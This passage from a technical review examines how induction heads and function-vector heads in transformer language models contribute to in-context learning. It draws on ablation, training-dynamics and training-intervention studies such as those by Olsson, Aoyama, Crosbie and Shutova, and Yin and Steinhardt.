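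Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were the main mechanism, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If induction heads were only one of several important mechanisms, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the change, which an ordinary one-layer model never does. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the same model with ordinary keys.

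The one-layer result weakens the alternative explanation that the phase change happens when a model learns to combine its layers in general. A one-layer model has only one attention layer and so cannot combine several, but it still improved once its keys included the preceding token.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that the experiment with smeared keys supports a claim that ablating a finished model cannot. Smeared keys change whether and when the circuit can form, so they provide evidence about whether the circuit's formation caused in-context learning to develop.

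However, the intervention may affect more than induction, because it gives every head access to the preceding token, and a head might use that token for something else. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models could have other mechanisms too, or could replace this one later in training.

### Switching off heads in small models

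Olsson and colleagues regard their ablations as their strongest evidence. They first ran a model normally and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to attend to the same places. They repeated this for every head in each of 200 copies saved during a small model's training, and measured the effect over 10,000 passages of text.

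From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. Removing an induction head tended to push individual predictions back towards what they had been before the phase change.

Keeping the attention patterns fixed makes the results easier to interpret, because the output of an attention-only model is then close to a simple sum of its heads' contributions. But it also hides most of the effect of previous-token heads, which determine where induction heads attend. The induction heads, which are the last step of the circuit, therefore appear to produce its whole effect.

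Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger, although it damaged the model. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge or the context. When it can't predict them from general knowledge, the context improves its predictions more, which widens the gap between early and late losses. A larger difference after an ablation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses its context better.

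The effects of removing a head are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because the removal can disturb the computations of later layers even if the head itself had no important role. Two heads may also do the same job, so that removing either one alone has little effect. In one six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

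They ran no ablations on the six larger models. Larger models have more heads to test and each test takes more computation, so a full set of ablations for a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues separately rated the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and the evidence that they account for most of it.

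| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating may be too high for large models, because the researchers saved few copies of them during training. The interval between copies doubled each time. The four smallest of the six larger models have copies at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. Induction heads could have formed a billion tokens before or after the token-loss difference rose, and the two events would still have looked simultaneous.

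A shared cause is also harder to rule out in large models, because they have many more heads and so more room for other mechanisms in which heads in different layers work together. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. If these mechanisms all form at the same time as induction heads, then above some model size they might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The smeared-key experiment does not rule this out, because it covered only models with one or two layers.

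After the phase change, the difference in loss that defines the score stays near 0.4 nats, even as the model's loss at the 50th token keeps falling. New mechanisms may be needed to keep it there, so Olsson and colleagues trust their explanation more for the phase change than for the end of training.

The measure also misses much of the difference between large and small models, because it compares the 50th token of a text with the 500th, and most of a large model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens.

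There is evidence that the mechanisms for using context can change long after the early window. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examines 45 training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly released language model, and counts the heads that retrieve information from the context. The number stayed around 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens of training, then rose steeply to between 300 and 449. The rise came after several hundred times as many tokens as the phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed, though this was a single training run and the timing may depend on its settings.

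Individual heads can also change roles. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which an ability persists while the components that implement it change, such as when induction heads later become function-vector heads. They also note that an abrupt change in a whole model can result from many heads developing gradually. A sudden rise in the token-loss difference therefore does not show that any one head appeared suddenly.

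### What determines when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues found the phase change at roughly the same point in models of very different sizes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider investigated what determines that point in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size (the number of sequences used for each update of the model's weights) and the context size (the length of each sequence).

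For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training. They approximated the curve with three straight segments, for the initial flat stretch, the steep rise and the final plateau. The onset is the point where the flat stretch meets the rise. With six openly released Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters added, they had 35 onsets to explain, and fitted this formula:

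updates before onset = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, C is the context size, and e^13.26 is about 574,000. For the Pythia models, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so the formula predicts that induction heads form after roughly 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23 per cent, but each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the model trains on about 55 per cent more text before induction heads form.

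The predicted and observed onsets, expressed in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. Both onsets are a number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the product of B and C varied by a factor of thousands, so even a mediocre formula would give a high correlation. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The formula still did well, explaining between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation over five such splits.

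Adding model size to the formula did not help. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a p-value of 0.97, so there was no sign of an effect. Within the margin of error, a model 100 times larger could still form its induction heads anywhere from about 45 per cent sooner to 80 per cent later. Even so, any effect of size is small compared with that of the training settings.

Aoyama and colleagues also measured associative recall directly, as the share of tokens in a repeated random sequence that the model predicts correctly. Recall accuracy always rose later than the prefix-matching score, because a head can start attending to the right place before its output is strong enough to make the right token the model's top prediction. The onset of accurate recall did not depend on model size either.

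The formula may not hold far outside the settings used to fit it. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had contexts of 8,192 tokens and saw about a million tokens per update, it predicts an onset at around 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. Their context is four times longer than any used in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads by making the right earlier token harder to find. The older study's long learning-rate warmup may also have contributed.

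#### Repeated pairs in the training text

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues tested this by sorting 64-token stretches of natural text by whether they contained a repeated pair, then mixing the two kinds in different proportions. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they formed. When only 30 per cent of the stretches contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

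They then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "vex lum pod kri vex lum kri pod", four of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.5. Of those four, only "vex" is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.25.

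In 60 models trained on text generated with different frequencies and reliabilities, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the number of repeated pairs is the same in both cases. This makes sense because copying what followed last time helps only when the same thing follows again. At a reliability of 0.1, that happens one time in ten, so copying is usually a mistake.

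Aoyama and colleagues summarised the boundary as reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378, so a frequency of 0.1 requires a reliability of about 0.37. The exact numbers probably do not carry over to natural text. The web text they used, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, has an average frequency of 0.46 and an average reliability of 0.14. That reliability is below the boundary of about 0.21 at that frequency, yet models trained on this text do form induction heads.

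*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) adds that no special batch of text seems to trigger the change. It traces induction heads to the training samples that influenced them most, and finds these samples spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in the critical window. They conclude that the influence of repetition builds up steadily until the model reaches a threshold. Later experiments trained models with copying suppressed, because correlations with natural text cannot show what a large model would do without the influence of repetition.

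#### Early onset and later ability

Models that form induction heads earlier do not always reach a lower final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that increasing the batch size up to 64 brought the onset forward and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again even though induction heads did not form any later. All these models saw the same billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates. They did not test whether models with earlier induction heads end up better at in-context learning.

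The lack of a size effect matters more for the claim about prediction. A model with 70 million parameters and one with 7 billion, trained with the same settings, form induction heads at about the same time. After the phase change, they should also have about the same token-loss difference. Few-shot ability, however, does depend on size. Olsson and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues' work on GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, which found that the ability to do particular tasks, such as arithmetic, can change abruptly as models get bigger.

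The time at which induction heads form therefore cannot explain why the larger model learns more from its examples. Induction heads may still be necessary for few-shot learning in both models. The larger model could give these heads better representations to match on, or have other mechanisms that use what the heads retrieve.

### Few-shot learning arrives in stages

Olsson and colleagues tracked the token-loss difference through training, but not few-shot accuracy. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, tracked both in a model of about a billion parameters. They saved a copy of the model every 200 updates, or about every 0.8 billion tokens. They distinguish three levels of in-context learning.

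At the lowest level, which Ren and colleagues call loss reduction, the model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. This began at the very start of training, which seems to conflict with the abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues reported, but the two groups used different baselines. Ren and colleagues compared the loss on later tokens with the average loss on the first 50, while Olsson and colleagues compared it with the loss on the 50th token. Models benefit from the first few dozen tokens even before the phase change, so a measure that includes those tokens would show improvement much earlier.

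For the higher levels, Ren and colleagues used prompts with examples such as "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1". The model has to work out that a fruit followed by a month gets 0, and a month followed by a fruit gets 1. Answering with any number, right or wrong, counts as format compliance, and giving the right number counts as pattern discovery.

Format compliance appeared at about 1.6 billion tokens in tasks with two labels and a little later in tasks with four or nine. By about 4 billion tokens, the model almost always answered with a number when it had 20 examples. Ren and colleagues date pattern discovery to about the same point, but this ability took much longer to develop. In harder tasks, where the model had to judge whether two words were related in a certain way, accuracy began to rise only at about 8 billion tokens. It levelled off at around 40 billion and was still imperfect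 even with 100 examples.

These tasks should favour copying, because the correct label usually appears in the prompt. The model learned to reproduce some label from the examples well before it could reliably choose the right one. In this run, few-shot accuracy also kept improving long after the point where the token-loss difference levels off in Olsson and colleagues' models. Whether in-context learning appears together with recall therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

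Ren and colleagues propose that a different kind of head helps with pattern discovery. A semantic induction head raises the logit of a token related to the one it attends to, rather than copying the attended token. For example, if a text has mentioned a pen and writing, the head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. The researchers looked for grammatical relations, such as subject and verb, and semantic relations, such as part and whole. In a fully trained model with 1.8 billion parameters, 5 to 15 heads represented each semantic relation.

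Some of these heads developed from the start of training, but others began only after 1,000 to 2,000 updates (about 4 to 8 billion tokens), when pattern discovery was emerging. Plain copying appeared earlier, with the copying scores of some heads beginning to rise after 200 updates. The scores of other heads began to fall after about 1,000. Ren and colleagues infer that copying helps the model reduce loss and follow the format, but can interfere with pattern discovery when the most easily copied label is wrong.

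The order of events is informative, but the explanation for it is tentative. Ren and colleagues trained one model and switched off none of its heads, so their only evidence that semantic heads help is timing. To plot how grammatical relations develop, they also chose heads whose scores rose, and in a model with many heads, some scores will rise at almost any given time. Their copying score does not test whether a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the early copying heads may not all be induction heads.

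*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar order with a different kind of head. It follows 3-billion-parameter models, some of which start shallow and become deeper during training as the researchers copy their layers. Most of the strongest induction heads in the final deepened models descended from heads that already did induction early in training. Function-vector heads, which encode a task, also spread through the copied layers but emerged later. A recall test early in training could therefore give a high score to a model that has not yet developed function-vector heads.

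## Switching off attention heads in trained models

During training, induction heads form at about the time a model starts to benefit from its context, but this timing doesn't show whether the finished model depends on them. Ablation, or switching heads off, tests this directly. Olsson and colleagues removed heads only in small models and measured only the token-loss difference. Later researchers removed induction heads from models with up to 20 billion parameters and measured few-shot accuracy, with conflicting results.

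### Zero ablation, mean ablation and the random-head control

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. This removes the information the head carries about the text, but also the part of its output that is nearly the same for every text, which later layers have adapted to during training. Suppose, to simplify, that a head's output is a single number that varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5. Setting it to 0 gives the later layers a value they never received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation instead sets the number to 5 at every position, a familiar value that contains no information about the text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, regards mean ablation as the more conservative method, since zeroing can make a head look more important than it is.

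Researchers usually compare the accuracy lost when they switch off induction heads with the accuracy lost when they switch off the same number of random heads. If accuracy falls by 30 points in the first case and 5 in the second, about 25 points of the loss are specific to the induction heads. Some layers matter more than others, so the comparison is fairest when the random heads come from the same layers as the induction heads.

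This control compares heads only with other heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an experiment that switched off the strongest induction head in small open models and measured how well the models still copied repeated text. Switching off the multilayer perceptron in the same layer reduced copying about as much or more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the perceptron.

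A large drop shows that the finished model relies on the removed heads, but it may rely on them only indirectly. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, for example, removing heads that track the wider context of a sequence made the induction heads less accurate. Crosbie and Shutova point out that a large drop also can't show that the removed heads are the only ones that matter, because the experiment disables only one part of the model. A small drop is harder to interpret, since other heads may be able to do the same job. Neither result shows what the model would have learned if trained without those heads.

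### The case for induction heads

The first evidence from a very large model was indirect. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Removing each head in turn would have taken thousands of runs per task, so they estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's loss was to small changes in that head's output.

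They then removed heads 10 per cent at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone. Largely the same heads mattered for different tasks. The importance rankings with one and five examples were slightly more similar to each other than either was to the ranking with no examples.

Bansal and colleagues checked where induction heads stood in this ranking by adding up the prefix-matching scores of the heads that remained at each stage of removal. The total stayed high after they removed the least important 20 per cent of heads, and fell steeply only after 40 per cent. The least important heads therefore do little prefix matching. Heads that mattered for few-shot prompts also tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered for prompts without examples, which fits the idea that induction helps a model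 use examples.

However, these are correlations. Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads as a group, so they couldn't tell whether those heads were important because of induction. Their result also shows that removing random heads is a weak comparison. If a model can do without most of its heads, a random sample will consist largely of heads it doesn't need, and removing almost any group chosen for a useful function will have a larger effect.

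#### Removing induction heads from two larger models

In the more direct test, Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and applied mean ablation to the top 1 or 3 per cent. That is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. For comparison, they ablated random heads from the same layers.

Some of their tasks used artificial patterns that the model could learn only from the prompt. In one, the model labels a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. In another, "grape shark" and "fig panda" are "Foo" because they pair a fruit with an animal, while "couch soldier" is "Bar" because it pairs furniture with a profession. When the question was "mango shark", the researchers left "mango monkey" out of the examples so that the model had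 to match categories rather than words. The table shows accuracy with ten examples; guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model and task | Intact (%) | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
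| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word categories | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Llama-3-8B scored close to chance on the letter task with 31 of its 1,024 heads removed. InternLM2-20B lost much less accuracy, and it still did fairly well on the word-category task when given ten examples. On a harder version with four categories and 20 examples, removing 3 per cent of its heads reduced its accuracy from 77.3 to 41.3 per cent, while removing random heads left it at 73.1 per cent.

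Crosbie and Shutova also tested models on seven ordinary language tasks, each with two possible answers. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When Llama-3-8B had to distinguish subjective from objective sentences, removing induction heads that made up 1 per cent of its heads cut this benefit by 63.8 per cent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 per cent. When the model classified the sentiment of film reviews, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113 per cent, so it did worse with examples than without them. On detecting hate speech, however, removing Llama's induction heads did not reduce the benefit clearly more than removing random ones.

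#### Blocking the attention pattern

A head with a high prefix-matching score may also have other functions, and ablation removes them all. Crosbie and Shutova therefore left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would require. For example, if "fig panda" came earlier in the prompt, a head processing "grape" could not attend to "panda", because "panda" had followed another fruit. In the letter tasks, they blocked only attention involving labels, colons and line breaks.

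In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in 1 per cent of the heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent when those heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in 3 per cent of the heads lowered accuracy more than removing them did, to 61.2 per cent rather than 72.5 per cent. A head that can't attend to its usual target still has to attend to something else, and may then add misleading information.

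This is good evidence that the heads contribute to these tasks through their induction pattern, but it covers only the artificial tasks. Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed also carried function vectors.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every attention head in each model an induction score and a function-vector score.

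Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the effect of ablating them. Testing on the same tasks would have made the chosen heads look too important, because the function-vector score measures how much a head's output helps a model answer few-shot prompts. Each test task had 100 prompts, each containing ten examples and a new question. The researchers applied mean ablation to between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads.

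At first they removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's findings. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads converged.

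#### Why sparing some heads changes the result

The convergence suggested that the groups of induction heads and function-vector heads increasingly contained the same heads. The strongest heads of each kind hardly overlap, but function-vector heads also tend to rank high on induction, so ablating enough induction heads will remove them too.

Pythia-6.9B, for example, has 1,024 heads, so its top 2 per cent is about 20 heads. A function-vector head that scores higher on induction than 92 per cent of the heads ranks about 82nd. Removing the 51 strongest induction heads (5 per cent) leaves it in place, but removing the strongest 102 (10 per cent) removes it too. Researchers would then attribute any resulting loss of accuracy to the removal of induction heads, even if the model lost accuracy because a function vector was missing.

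To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with an exclusion rule. When removing induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads and removed the next induction heads on the list instead. When removing function-vector heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2 per cent of induction heads.

With this rule, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, they had similar effects. The main finding also held with zero ablation and with replacing a head's output with that of another head.

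The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. Yin and Steinhardt measured it on 10,000 texts with the same exclusion rule. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither removal had a clear effect. Induction heads can therefore matter for predicting a long document but hardly at all for answering a few-shot prompt. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who measured only the token-loss difference.

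#### What explains the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova

The choice of measure can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. This is plausible for large ablations but less so for small ones. Crosbie and Shutova saw large drops in Llama-3-8B after removing about ten heads. If the overlap there is at most 15 per cent, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, those ten would include no more than one or two of the top function-vector heads. For the explanation to hold, those one or two heads would have to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

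The choice of tasks probably matters too. Crosbie and Shutova used only classification, where a head that looks up labels can supply the answer. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, including translation and naming capitals. An average over mostly abstractive tasks will tend to understate how much induction heads matter for extractive ones. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiments without switching off the function-vector heads would show how much of the conflict comes from the tasks.

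The selection method also favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt select these heads for improving few-shot answers, and induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents direct leakage, but the test used to select function-vector heads is still very similar to the final one. This weakens the finding that function-vector heads matter more, though it doesn't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

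*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models into those that support the right answer and those that work against it. Zeroing the opposing group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting. Yin and Steinhardt's results may therefore understate the importance of the helpful heads, because removing both kinds together could hide part of the helpful heads' contribution.

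### How the two kinds of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight copies of each Pythia model, saved at different points in its 143,000 training steps. Each step updates the weights once, on about 2.1 million tokens. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and grew stronger until the end of training. These timings are approximate because they come from only eight copies per model.

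Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and kept rising throughout training. Function-vector heads therefore can't explain the early gains unless they were already useful while their scores were still very low. Induction heads are a natural candidate to explain those gains, but Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in fully trained models, so they can't confirm this.

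Many of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors started as induction heads. Early in training, they had induction scores comparable to those of heads that stayed specialised in induction. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had carried strong function vectors earlier in training.

They offer two conjectures about this pattern. One is that induction is simple enough to learn early and helps the model develop function vectors, which then replace it because they work better. This would explain the order of events, the one-way change and the small effect of removing induction heads from a trained model. It does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

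If this account is right, induction heads could be essential during training and nearly useless for few-shot prompts afterwards. Ablating them in the finished model would not reveal their contribution to training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

The other account is that function-vector heads combine induction with a further mechanism. These heads still perform induction, but their induction scores fall because their attention also serves other purposes. This would explain why heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still does a lot of damage, which shouldn't happen if the useful heads combine both mechanisms.

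The objection is not decisive, because the exclusion rule spares only the top 2 per cent of induction heads, and a head just below that cut-off may still do some induction. But a head can rank high without scoring high, since most heads do almost no induction. In Llama-3-8B, only about 3 per cent have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. It is unclear whether the remaining function-vector heads do enough induction to matter.

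Some heads seem to combine the two. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tests a model on prompts containing 16 sums, each with an answer that is one too high, followed by a new sum to be answered in the same way. The intact model did so in 86 per cent of cases. After the researchers removed six heads, it gave the ordinary answer every time. Removing six random heads had little effect. The six heads are arranged much like an induction circuit, but together they write the instruction "add one" rather than a token from the prompt. A score that records only literal copying could easily misclassify such heads.

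### Copying shared among many heads

The best reply to Yin and Steinhardt is that many heads can copy, so even if few-shot learning depends on induction, removing the strongest induction heads may have little effect on it because the remaining heads can still copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, and heads below that threshold may contribute too.

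Wang's study tests this kind of redundancy directly. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Only copying can make the second block easier to predict, so the drop in average loss from the first block to the second measures how well the model copies. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a drop of 12.40. After mean ablation of the five strongest induction heads, the loss fell from 12.51 to 7.65, a drop of 4.86, which is about 61 per cent smaller.

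Wang then removed a larger group of heads. Wang calculated from the weights how closely each head's output matched what later heads read, divided the heads into groups of strongly connected heads, and removed the group with most of the strongest induction heads. The control was a random set of the same size from outside the group.

| Model | Heads in the group | Gain lost without five induction heads (%) | Gain lost without the group (%) | Gain lost without random heads (%) |
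|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

A loss above 100 per cent means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The two smaller GPT-2 models gave the clearest results. Switching off the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2-medium barely affected its copying, but switching off the group of 47 almost stopped it.

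The other rows need more caution. In GPT-2-large, the group contains a quarter of all the heads, and removing it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model was badly damaged overall. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads had such a large effect that Wang does not count the result as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control matched by layer had to take 222 of its heads from the group itself. That control destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain. Only the control without layer matching, shown in the table, left copying almost intact.

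The groups also contain other kinds of head, such as a previous-token head in GPT-2's group. Removing this head alone reduced the gain by only 1.9 per cent. Removing 24 other members, but keeping the five strongest induction heads, reduced it by 13.5 per cent. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9 per cent, even though the same five induction heads were still in place. The members of the group can evidently replace one another to a large extent, perhaps because several of them can record the previous token. The redundancy therefore extends to the whole circuit, not just to extra induction heads.

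#### How far redundancy weakens Yin and Steinhardt's result

At 20 per cent, Yin and Steinhardt removed about 205 of the 1,024 heads in their largest Pythia model, far more than five. This also reduced the token-loss difference, so the remaining heads did not fully compensate. Redundancy is therefore less likely to have hidden the whole effect on few-shot accuracy.

But the heads that Yin and Steinhardt left on could also have preserved some copying. Most function-vector heads rank high on induction, and the exclusion rule keeps the best of them from being switched off. Yin and Steinhardt didn't measure copying, so it is unclear how much remained. A stronger test would remove heads until the model can no longer copy a random sequence, then compare its few-shot accuracy with that of a model damaged to a similar degree elsewhere. Wang's experiments come close to the first half of this test,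 but include no few-shot tasks.

Redundancy may also be less of a problem in few-shot tasks than in copying random tokens. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an ablation of Llama-3.1-8B on tasks similar to Crosbie and Shutova's letter patterns. Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing more than three left the model unable to detect the patterns. On this kind of task, the remaining heads seem unable to make up for the loss of a few.

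Redundancy therefore weakens the conclusion that few-shot learning in a trained model doesn't need induction. It has much less effect on the narrower finding that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads on Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, because removing function-vector heads greatly reduced performance even though they could have backups too.

### Recalling a list in order

Two studies from 2026 test newer models on a task that should suit induction heads particularly well. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which a list of 14 letters was followed by an exact copy, with ten lists in all. The model had to copy the last list itself. They measured how often the model followed one letter with the next letter on the list. They chose their random heads from outside the 300 strongest induction heads.

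Instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B continued in the right order 98 per cent of the time. Removing its 50 strongest induction heads, about 5 per cent of all its heads, cut this to 28 per cent, while removing 50 random heads cut it to 90 per cent. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 97 per cent to zero when its strongest induction heads were removed, but scored 100 per cent without random heads. With 100 heads removed, however, the same Qwen model did worse without random heads than without induction heads. Base Llama also did slightly worse without 25 random heads than without 25 induction heads. Mistral and Gemma models could not do the task reliably even with all their heads.

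In a simpler test, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word at index 250. Most models gave the word that had followed it a higher probability than other words, and removing induction heads generally reduced this preference. Mean ablation gave similar results to zero ablation, but with smaller drops. The damage was not very specific to induction heads in the base version of Gemma-2-9b, where the probability of the next word fell from 7.1 to 0.2 per cent without 100 induction heads and to 0.5 per cent without 100 random heads.

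*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test in which one token recurs several times, each time followed by a different token. The researchers compared four transformers at four levels of ablation. In 13 of the 16 cases, removing induction heads reduced the probability of the following tokens more than removing random heads did. The median difference was only 0.0035 percentage points, partly because the models spread their predictions over many tokens. In another test, the prompt contained five short sequences with the same middle token, and the model had to use the token before the middle one to choose the right ending. Removing induction heads often made the model spread its probability over the endings of the other sequences.

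These results are evidence that induction heads contribute to exact, ordered recall, and the effect is large in the list-copying task, which uses a few-shot prompt. But the answer in that task is copied verbatim from the prompt, so this result provides little evidence about abstractive tasks.

The transformers in the two studies have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* confirms Yin and Steinhardt's split between the two measures in three newer but even smaller models. The largest model from which any of these researchers specifically removed induction heads is InternLM2-20B, but Crosbie and Shutova, who ran that experiment, did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more as models grow, but they compared models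 only up to 7 billion parameters, so whether the trend continues in much larger models is unknown.

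## Training language models with less copying, or more

To find out whether a model needs induction heads to learn, researchers have to change its training and see which abilities still develop. Ablating the heads after training cannot show this. The model may depend on them only because they formed first, or, as Yin and Steinhardt conjecture, they may help function-vector heads develop and then become less important.

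Olsson and colleagues used smeared keys to make induction easier to learn, but they did so only in models with one or two layers. Later experiments have made copying either less or more rewarding in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters by a method they call HAPAX. The name comes from "hapax legomena", the linguistic term for words that occur only once in a text. The model reads the same text as an ordinary model, but the loss ignores every token that an induction circuit could have predicted. These are the tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same context:

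masked positions = all j for which (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) at some earlier position i

In "vex lum pod kri vex lum kri", the rule masks only the second "lum", because "vex lum" has occurred before. The second "vex" and the second "kri" still count towards the loss because "kri vex" and "lum kri" are new pairs, so copying would not have predicted either word.

The rule masked 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7 per cent. For comparison, Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the same text, with the same settings and initial weights.

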